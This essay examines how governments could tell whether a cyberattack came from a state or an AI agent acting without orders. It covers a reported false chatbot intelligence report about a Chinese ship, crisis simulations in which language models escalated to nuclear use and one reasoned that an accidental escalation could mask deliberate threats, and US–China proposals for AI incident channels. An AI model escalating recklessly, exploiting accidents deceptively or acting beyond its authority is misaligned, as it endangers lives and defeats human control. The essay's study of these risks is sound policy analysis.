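Even above the threshold, a government may do better to wait. If the probability that a state attacked is 90%, the expected loss is 28 units from retaliation and 37 from containment, so retaliation looks better. But if the government could first find out who attacked, it would retaliate against a state and contain an agent, and its expected loss would fall to 19. Investigating is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than 9 units of loss, including any damage the delay allows. At the threshold itself, the limit is about 16. RAND's participants had good reason to want faster attribution, because an answer is most useful before the government has committed to a response.

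Real ministers don't have these numbers, and they may disagree about all of them. A minister who thinks that backing down would destroy the country's credibility will put *H* much higher than a colleague who doesn't. They may then argue about the evidence when they actually disagree about how much harm a wrong decision would do.

### First steps that suit either cause

Participants in the exercise looked for what they called no-regret options, steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

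The hospital's government could do much the same in the first hours. It could disconnect the affected machines, switch the hospital to paper records, and copy the logs to a place the intruder can't reach. It could also ask the large AI developers to check whether one of their agents was responsible. These steps would help against either a foreign service or a misaligned agent, and the government could take them without accusing anyone.

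"No regret" actions can still do harm. Isolating a data centre may cut off an ambulance service that rents computers there, and RAND's participants wanted to know far more about such side effects. They also doubted that the US government could shut down dangerous systems selectively. It didn't know which ones were vulnerable, private companies owned most of them, and some of the manufacturers were abroad. The government might have to disconnect too much or too little unless it had prepared a list and spoken to the companies beforehand.

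Some precautions are dangerous if a rival government doesn't know the reason for them. Moving military command to a backup network protects it whether the attacker is a misaligned AI or a state, but a rival that sees the move may conclude that war is near. A government can reduce this danger by leaving its ships and aircraft where they are while it secures its networks.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

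A government can also get the facts wrong without any attacker. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) describes a case that CNN reported on 18 September 2026, citing four anonymous sources. In spring 2026, American forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report stated that it was carrying nuclear weapons components.

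The United States was then at war with Iran. An analyst for a US special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

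Officials called off the operation after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake, according to BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*. By then, military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

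The second claim is one person's opinion, and boarding the ship might not have led to war, since China might have responded only with a furious protest. But the crew might have resisted, or a Chinese warship might have been nearby, and the Americans would have been searching for weapons parts that probably weren't there. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The Pentagon did not respond to requests for comment, so the account comes entirely from the four sources.

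The threshold helps explain why the operation got so far. The American government had gone to war over its vow to keep nuclear weapons from Iran, so letting a real shipment through would have seemed very harmful. When *H* is that high, officials will act on weaker evidence, and a false report can do more damage than when tensions are lower.

The report's appearance probably contributed too. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, which follows CNN's text closely, says the report used a format that military officials trust. Readers could not easily tell that its central claim came from a chatbot. Several sources told CNN that young analysts in particular tend to believe these tools too readily, and one said that such errors had happened elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. BOL News adds that the agencies have no common standard for checking what the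 tools produce.

### Counting the same mistake twice

The same kind of error could affect the decision about who attacked the hospital. Suppose the government starts with a 60% probability that a state did it, and asks an AI tool to analyse the logs. In this invented example, the tool blames a state in 90% of the cases where a state is responsible, and also in 40% of the cases where an agent is. If the tool blames a state, the probability rises to:

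0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 77%

This is below the 82% threshold, so the government should hold back. Suppose a second agency repeats the tool's answer in its own report, and ministers mistake this for independent confirmation. They count the same evidence twice and arrive at 88%, which is enough to retaliate, although they have learned nothing new.

Intelligence agencies had this problem long before AI, whenever two reports turned out to come from the same informant. AI tools make it more likely because many agencies may use the same few models. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. Two analysts using differently named chatbots could therefore be consulting the same model, with the same weaknesses, without realising it.

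### The false alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet nuclear strike on its way. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. Officers checked the readings directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. Data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system.

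As with the Chinese ship, the threat existed only in the government's own computers, aircraft were in the air because of it, and people stopped the process by checking the original data. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later complained to President Carter about the danger. His complaint was reasonable because Soviet officers who noticed the American alert would have had to guess what it meant.

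NORAD's officers could compare readings from two different kinds of instrument, because a missile gives off heat that satellites detect and also reflects radar waves. A government investigating a cyberattack may have only one set of logs, stored on computers that the intruder could alter. The closest equivalent to a second instrument is another organisation's records, as in the Hugging Face case, but getting access to those usually takes much longer than a few minutes.

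Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked Chinese specialists about the ship. Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. Shen Yi of Fudan University wanted the two governments to set up ways to stop technical failures from turning into security crises, and thought they could do so without sharing military models or sensitive data. The newspaper has an obvious interest in embarrassing the United States, but checking several sources, as Tian recommended, did keep both cases from getting worse.

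### An AI that attacks and an AI that misinforms

The chatbot in the ship case gave a wrong answer, which is a failure of reliability, not an attack. It had no access to ships or aircraft, and there is no sign that it was pursuing a goal of its own. People decided what to do about the answer. If they had boarded the ship, that would have been an intentional act by the United States, which would have been responsible for it under the ordinary rules about its armed forces.

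Any escalation would therefore have been inadvertent rather than accidental. The Americans saw the boarding as a limited step to stop a weapons shipment, but China, knowing the real cargo, might have seen it as an attack on its trade.

The two also call for different defences. Restricting the AI's access or switching it off would not have helped with the ship, because the false report was already circulating among officers who had never used the chatbot. The useful defences were a label showing which claims came from an AI tool, and someone with the time and authority to check them before the aircraft took off.

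Both kinds of AI could be involved in one crisis. A company's agent could break into the hospital, and a government chatbot could then wrongly attribute the attack to a foreign intelligence service. Ministers might retaliate even though no one in the foreign government was involved and everyone in their own was acting in good faith.

Keeping a human in charge is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Humans also controlled the operation against the ship, and they nearly carried it out because of what a chatbot had told one of them.

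### Language models in simulated crises

Officials may ask a language model what to do, as well as what happened. In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let models run invented countries. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and a few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are now several generations old.

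*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

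At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25% of 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

Payne's game also included accidents, in which the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. The software disclosed the change only to that model, and its opponent saw just the action. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games, so the models often faced a small-scale version of the attribution problem, in which they could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

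Two of the three all-out wars came from such accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited", in the other. The software raised both to the maximum. The models sometimes exploited their own accidents. In one game, Claude reasoned that an unintended escalation could serve as cover for deliberate nuclear threats, because the opponent would see both as part of a plan. A government whose AI agent attacked without authorization might also be tempted to let its rival believe the attack was intentional.

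Deadlines had a large effect, at least on GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. Payne warns that the deadlines came with particular stories, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. If the effect is real, a model that has passed a test without a deadline could still give reckless advice to ministers who face one.

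### How much the simulations prove

The game encouraged some of this aggression. Every game had a winner, the countries were imaginary, and in some of the stories models were told that their opportunity might not come again. A model that treats the exercise as a game to win has little reason to surrender. The experiment also had no human players for comparison, although Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China simulation in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

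Jensen and colleagues instead asked models for advice on single decisions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied which country the model was advising and how urgent the danger sounded. Each of eight models answered 9,514 questions five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

These results look much less alarming than Payne's. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and most of those were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

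Part of the gap arises because a low rate of nuclear use per choice can add up over a long crisis. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. The rest probably comes from the rivalry, the deadlines and the need to win, since a model answering one question has no opponent.

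For a government that wants advice, the lack of consistency may be a bigger problem than the average. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, although only the order of the options changed. A minister who gets one confident recommendation can't see that the same model might have recommended something else a minute later. Recommendations also varied by country, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences could be strategically justified, since countries' situations differ.

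Asking a model the same question several times and shuffling the options would at least reveal when its advice is unstable. Removing the deadline from the question might also help. But a chatbot that misreads a ship's manifest may give the same wrong answer every time, and someone would have to check the manifest itself to find the mistake.

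## How could a government convince another that its AI acted without orders?

Suppose investigators trace the attack on the hospital to servers in a rival country, and that country's government denies responsibility. It would do so whether a company's agent had broken in without orders or its own intelligence service had sent the agent. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Channel 4 News in September 2026 that if an American agent hacks a Chinese website, or a Chinese agent an American one, each government needs a way to convince the other that nobody ordered it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing thought the danger was greater when the two countries trust each other less, because neither would know whether it was facing a faulty model or a deliberate act.

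### Why a denial proves little

A statement is useful evidence only if a liar would be much less likely to make it. In this invented example, the hospital's government starts with a 60% probability that the rival ordered the attack. A government that gave no order would always deny involvement, and one that did would deny it 95% of the time. After the denial, the probability of an order is:

0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 1) = 59%

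The denial has lowered it by only one percentage point.

A warning that arrives before the hospital notices anything is much better evidence. If an agent from its country had acted without orders, a government might warn the victim only half the time, since it often wouldn't know about the agent. A government that had ordered the attack would rarely want to warn the victim, so suppose it would do so 5% of the time. A warning then lowers the probability that the government ordered the attack from 60% to 13%, while the absence of one raises it to 74%. An honest government that didn't know about the agent would therefore come under more suspicion, which could easily happen when developers take weeks to discover what their own agents have done.

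Governments faced this problem before AI agents. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, killing nobody. India took two days to admit the launch, and Pakistan complained that it had received no immediate warning, although the two armies have a hotline. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation. India instead held its own and dismissed three air force officers, which Pakistan called inadequate. Pakistan still didn't retaliate. The missile itself probably helped India's case more than anything Indian officials said, because a country starting a war would be unlikely to fire a single unarmed missile.

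### Making the claim believable

To be believed, a government has to do something it would be much less willing to do if it were lying. An early warning meets this test if it includes what the hospital needs to stop the attack, such as the stolen passwords and the addresses of the servers being used. An intelligence service that wanted the hospital offline would ruin its own operation by sending these. A guilty government would lose almost nothing by sending a vague warning as the hospital's screens went blank. Warning early also has drawbacks for an honest government, because it reveals to a rival that one of its laboratories has lost control of an agent, and the rival may take any later correction for a lie.

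The agent's logs can show where its instructions came from. They are most convincing if they match unpublished details in the hospital's own records. But they may also reveal how the model works, what other networks the agent entered, and which weaknesses the developer hasn't fixed. A military would reveal even more by sharing its logs. The government will therefore want to share only part of the logs, and the other side may suspect that the missing part contains the order.

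Cryptography can reduce this problem. A developer can regularly compute a short digital fingerprint of its logs and deposit it with an organisation that both governments trust. Any later change to the logs would produce a different fingerprint. With a suitable design, the developer can reveal only the entries from the hours that concern the hospital and still prove that nobody has altered them since the deposit. The fingerprint doesn't prove that the entries were true when they were recorded, and an intelligence service could keep its orders out of the logs.

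Outside inspectors could examine the computers, question the staff and publish only their conclusions, so the rival would learn fewer secrets. A private laboratory might tolerate this, as OpenAI did when it let researchers read its agents' transcripts. An intelligence agency probably wouldn't, especially if its rival had to approve the inspectors. Inspectors would also find it hard to prove that nobody gave an order, because an officer might have given one verbally. A government can therefore clear itself more easily when the agent belongs to a company than when it belongs to the government's own military.

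A visible shutdown is weak evidence that a government didn't order an attack. If the accused government announces that it will stop the agent at noon and the intrusion ends at noon, the hospital benefits, but a government that had ordered the attack could do the same. Switching off every copy of the model until the developer found the fault would be more convincing. An honest government has its own reason to do this, since the fault might cause damage at home next, while a guilty one knows there is no fault and would be giving up a useful system only to support its story. In both cases, the accusing government might learn from the interruptions which ministries and companies rely on the model.

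Compensation is good evidence only if it exceeds what the attack was worth to the government paying it. An intelligence service that had copied valuable military plans might willingly pay for the hospital's new computers. Even large payments may not convince a government that distrusts the one paying. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States apologised, blamed faulty maps, and paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building. The CIA dismissed an officer. China's government still rejected the explanation. Voters can also see payment as a confession, which is one reason governments often pay without admitting liability.

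### An excuse that others could abuse

If governments start to accept claims that an AI acted alone, a state could order an attack and use the same excuse. In the earlier deterrence example, a 30% chance of losing 100 units kept a foreign service from an attack that would have gained it 20. Suppose the service can blame a stray agent, others believe it half the time, and it loses nothing when they do. Its expected loss falls from 30 to 15, which is less than the gain of 20, so the attack becomes worthwhile.

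One remedy is to make the excuse expensive even when others accept it. If a government has to pay 34 units in compensation for a genuine accident, the attacker's expected loss is:

0.3 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 34) = 20.1

This is just enough to deter the attack, but it also discourages honesty. A government whose agent really did act without orders would lose 34 if it admitted this. If it kept quiet and faced the same chances of exposure and disbelief as the attacker, it would lose only about 20 on average.

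A discount for early warning could solve this. If a government that warned in time paid only 15, an honest one would do better by speaking up. A guilty government could claim the discount too, but it would have to tell the hospital how to stop the attack. If that reduced its gain from 20 to less than 15, the attack would no longer be worthwhile.

Even then, a warning may become less useful as governments learn how others judge it. In the first example, a warning lowered the probability of an order to 13% because guilty governments sent one only 5% of the time. If they learned to send convincing warnings 40% of the time, the probability would be about 55%, and a warning would be little more useful than a denial. The hospital's government should therefore check whether a warning's details were accurate and arrived early enough to help, and be more suspicious if the same country reports several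 accidents that all damage its rivals.

### The Cold War agreements

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its messages for Moscow to a telegraph runner. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled hoping that the runner wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way to the telegraph office. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It carried typed text rather than voice, which gave each side time to translate and think, and left a record.

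President Johnson used the line during the Six-Day War of 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship in the Mediterranean. He told Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Without the message, Soviet officers watching the aircraft would have had to guess where they were going.

The Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971 required the two governments to inform each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. The owner of the weapon also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. Both governments had to report unidentified objects on missile warning systems, signs of interference with those systems, and planned missile launches beyond their own territory in the other's direction.

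The word "unexplained" let a government report an incident before it knew the cause. The same rule would suit an AI agent, whose developer may know that it has escaped long before knowing why. But a government usually knows how many missiles it has and can tell if one is missing, while copies of an AI agent are harder to count and may belong to a company that has told the government nothing.

Christian Ruhl argued in a 2024 Lawfare article that the 1963 and 1971 agreements could serve as models for AI. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, he thought they would let the United States and China reduce risks without first settling disputes over issues like chip exports. In one of his scenarios, an American military system loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the United States wants to tell China that the swarm's behaviour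 is unintended. In another, China learns that a third country's AI is building up resources on stock markets and trying to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure, and calls the United States for help.

A hotline would work better in the second scenario because neither government is under suspicion. In the first, China would have only America's word that the behaviour was unintended, so the United States would also need to show that it was recalling or disabling the system.

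Rival governments could also share information about military systems that use machine learning before an accident happens. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests doing this through an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. A government that already knew what a rival's system normally did would be better able to recognise a malfunction.

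### The talks between the United States and China

China announced an AI dialogue after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States had issued no similar statement.

In September, shortly before China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington, two participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue published proposals for both governments. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed banning AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear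 weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also called for protection for energy, finance and healthcare, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so the two countries wouldn't use the phrase for different levels of autonomy.

Jiang worried that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and that the other country would mistake the response for an attack. A hotline would let a government report that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

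If a government has promised under Sisson's rule that humans will approve every such attack, it can't blame its own military's AI without admitting that it broke the promise. That would make the excuse less attractive to a government that ordered the attack, but it would also make it harder for a government whose AI did act without orders to say so.

Neither government publicly endorsed these proposals. On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng for talks in New York. Bessent told reporters afterward that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Business Standard, *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026).

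The summit followed a few days later, and each government published its own text. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The next exchange would take place by November, and the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) has almost the same sentences but calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". It adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

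Neither text defines an incident or specifies who would answer a call, and these omissions matter more than the difference in names. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other.

On 10 November, Bessent spoke of a planned channel for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents and of talks on how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). About a week later, VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cited a Reuters report that the channel was not yet operational. Until then, the United States and China had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

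Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than a principle Xi and President Biden endorsed in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons.

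No written statement released after the talks included the Shenzhen understanding, according to VOA. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says China's official news agency reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". But the Chinese foreign ministry's account named no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech report also says the American government hasn't explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

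Such an understanding does little to help the government of the hospital's country. A break-in at a hospital may not count as a "major" operation, and an officer who approved a campaign in general terms might satisfy the rule without knowing that the hospital was a target.

The two militaries have kept talking. They met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that their memorandum was still unfinished and that differing views within the American administration had slowed progress. At the start of December the two governments were also arguing over chip exports and an American warning about the risks of doing business in China. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of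 growing risks for American firms* reports that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. As of early December, there was no public sign that the AI channel had begun to work.

### What a working channel needs

A government can't warn another about an AI agent it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the Medicare case, the American government could not have given a warning for at least the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the breach.

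The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, similarly defines an incident as a sudden event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Triolo suggests a much lower threshold, which an agent would probably meet by accessing websites in the other country without authorisation.

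Triolo's threshold seems better for preventing mistaken retaliation. An agent that entered a nuclear command network and only read a few files would do no immediate damage, but the victim might think an attack was coming. The Medicare breach would also have fallen below a threshold based on damage. But a rule that covered every minor intrusion could produce so many notices that officials stopped reading them. To avoid this, the governments could require immediate notice for a short list of sensitive targets, such as nuclear systems, power grids and hospitals, and a monthly summary of everything else.

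The people who receive a notice must also understand it and know whom to tell. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway and thought it might be an American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crews. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before officers concluded that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

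Triolo therefore wants dedicated technical staff. Sisson told VOA that leaders in both countries should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems. Existing lines are poorly suited to this. Elmgren and Koh note that the US–China Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two militaries, requires 48 hours' notice for a call. They would place the AI channel in civilian agencies, which they think are less likely to cut contact in a political dispute. In one version, the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, would deal with China's foreign ministry and its internet regulator. Regular exchanges between crises would keep the staff in practice.

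Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and leave attribution to others. This might make both governments more willing to use it, but much of the credibility problem would remain. Elmgren and Koh also want other mechanisms to handle clearly hostile attacks by states, although officials may not know in the first hours whether an attack fits that description. The channel could carry an early warning and the addresses of the affected servers, but the governments would need another arrangement for sharing logs and admitting inspectors.

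Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing dialogue, with technical and industry representatives taking part, to agree on definitions and notification procedures, exchange information routinely, and review incidents afterwards. Reviewers could compare the two sides' records and check whether the first warning was accurate. Governments would then have some basis for deciding whether to believe the next one.

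### Doubts about the channel

Critics doubt that the American and Chinese governments trust each other enough to believe each other's warnings. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless, as The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports. If an AI agent belonging to one of these companies broke into a hospital, American officials who already suspect China's leaders of knowing what the companies do would be unlikely to believe that those leaders didn't know.

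Both governments also worry that safety measures will slow them down. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, while Beijing sees some calls for slower development as attempts to hold China back. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be about as much as the relationship currently allows.

Supporters reply that the two countries don't need to trust each other to see a benefit in talking. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of the institution's unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University to "mutual interest, not mutual trust", since both governments recognise that AI could cause unintended escalation. Elmgren and Koh would make the channel voluntary and limit it to communication, with no enforceable duties on either side. This largely answers the fear of losing the AI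 race, because a country can tell a rival about an escaped agent without having to stop building better ones. The fear of revealing secrets remains, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Columnist Catherine Thorbecke also points out in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times) that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. She would prefer companies and researchers to exchange safety information directly. That might prevent some incidents, but a government that has just suffered one will still want an explanation from the other government.

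The hardest objection to answer is that China has often ignored such lines. Elmgren and Koh report that China did not answer American calls after the bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999 or after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. In 2023 Beijing declined a Pentagon call about a suspected Chinese spy balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officials don't want to speak to the United States until their leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

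Ruhl considers this record a reason to work harder on crisis communication. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Practice may help, but it won't give a junior official permission to speak. A text line like the one set up in 1963 would partly avoid this problem when an American agent acts without orders, because Chinese technicians could read the warning and protect their networks before anyone decided how to reply. When a Chinese agent does so, the warning has to come from China and might wait days for approval. Both governments would therefore have to authorise their technical staff in advance to send a short first notice. It would give the time, the affected systems and the addresses to block, and leave the explanation to the countries' leaders.
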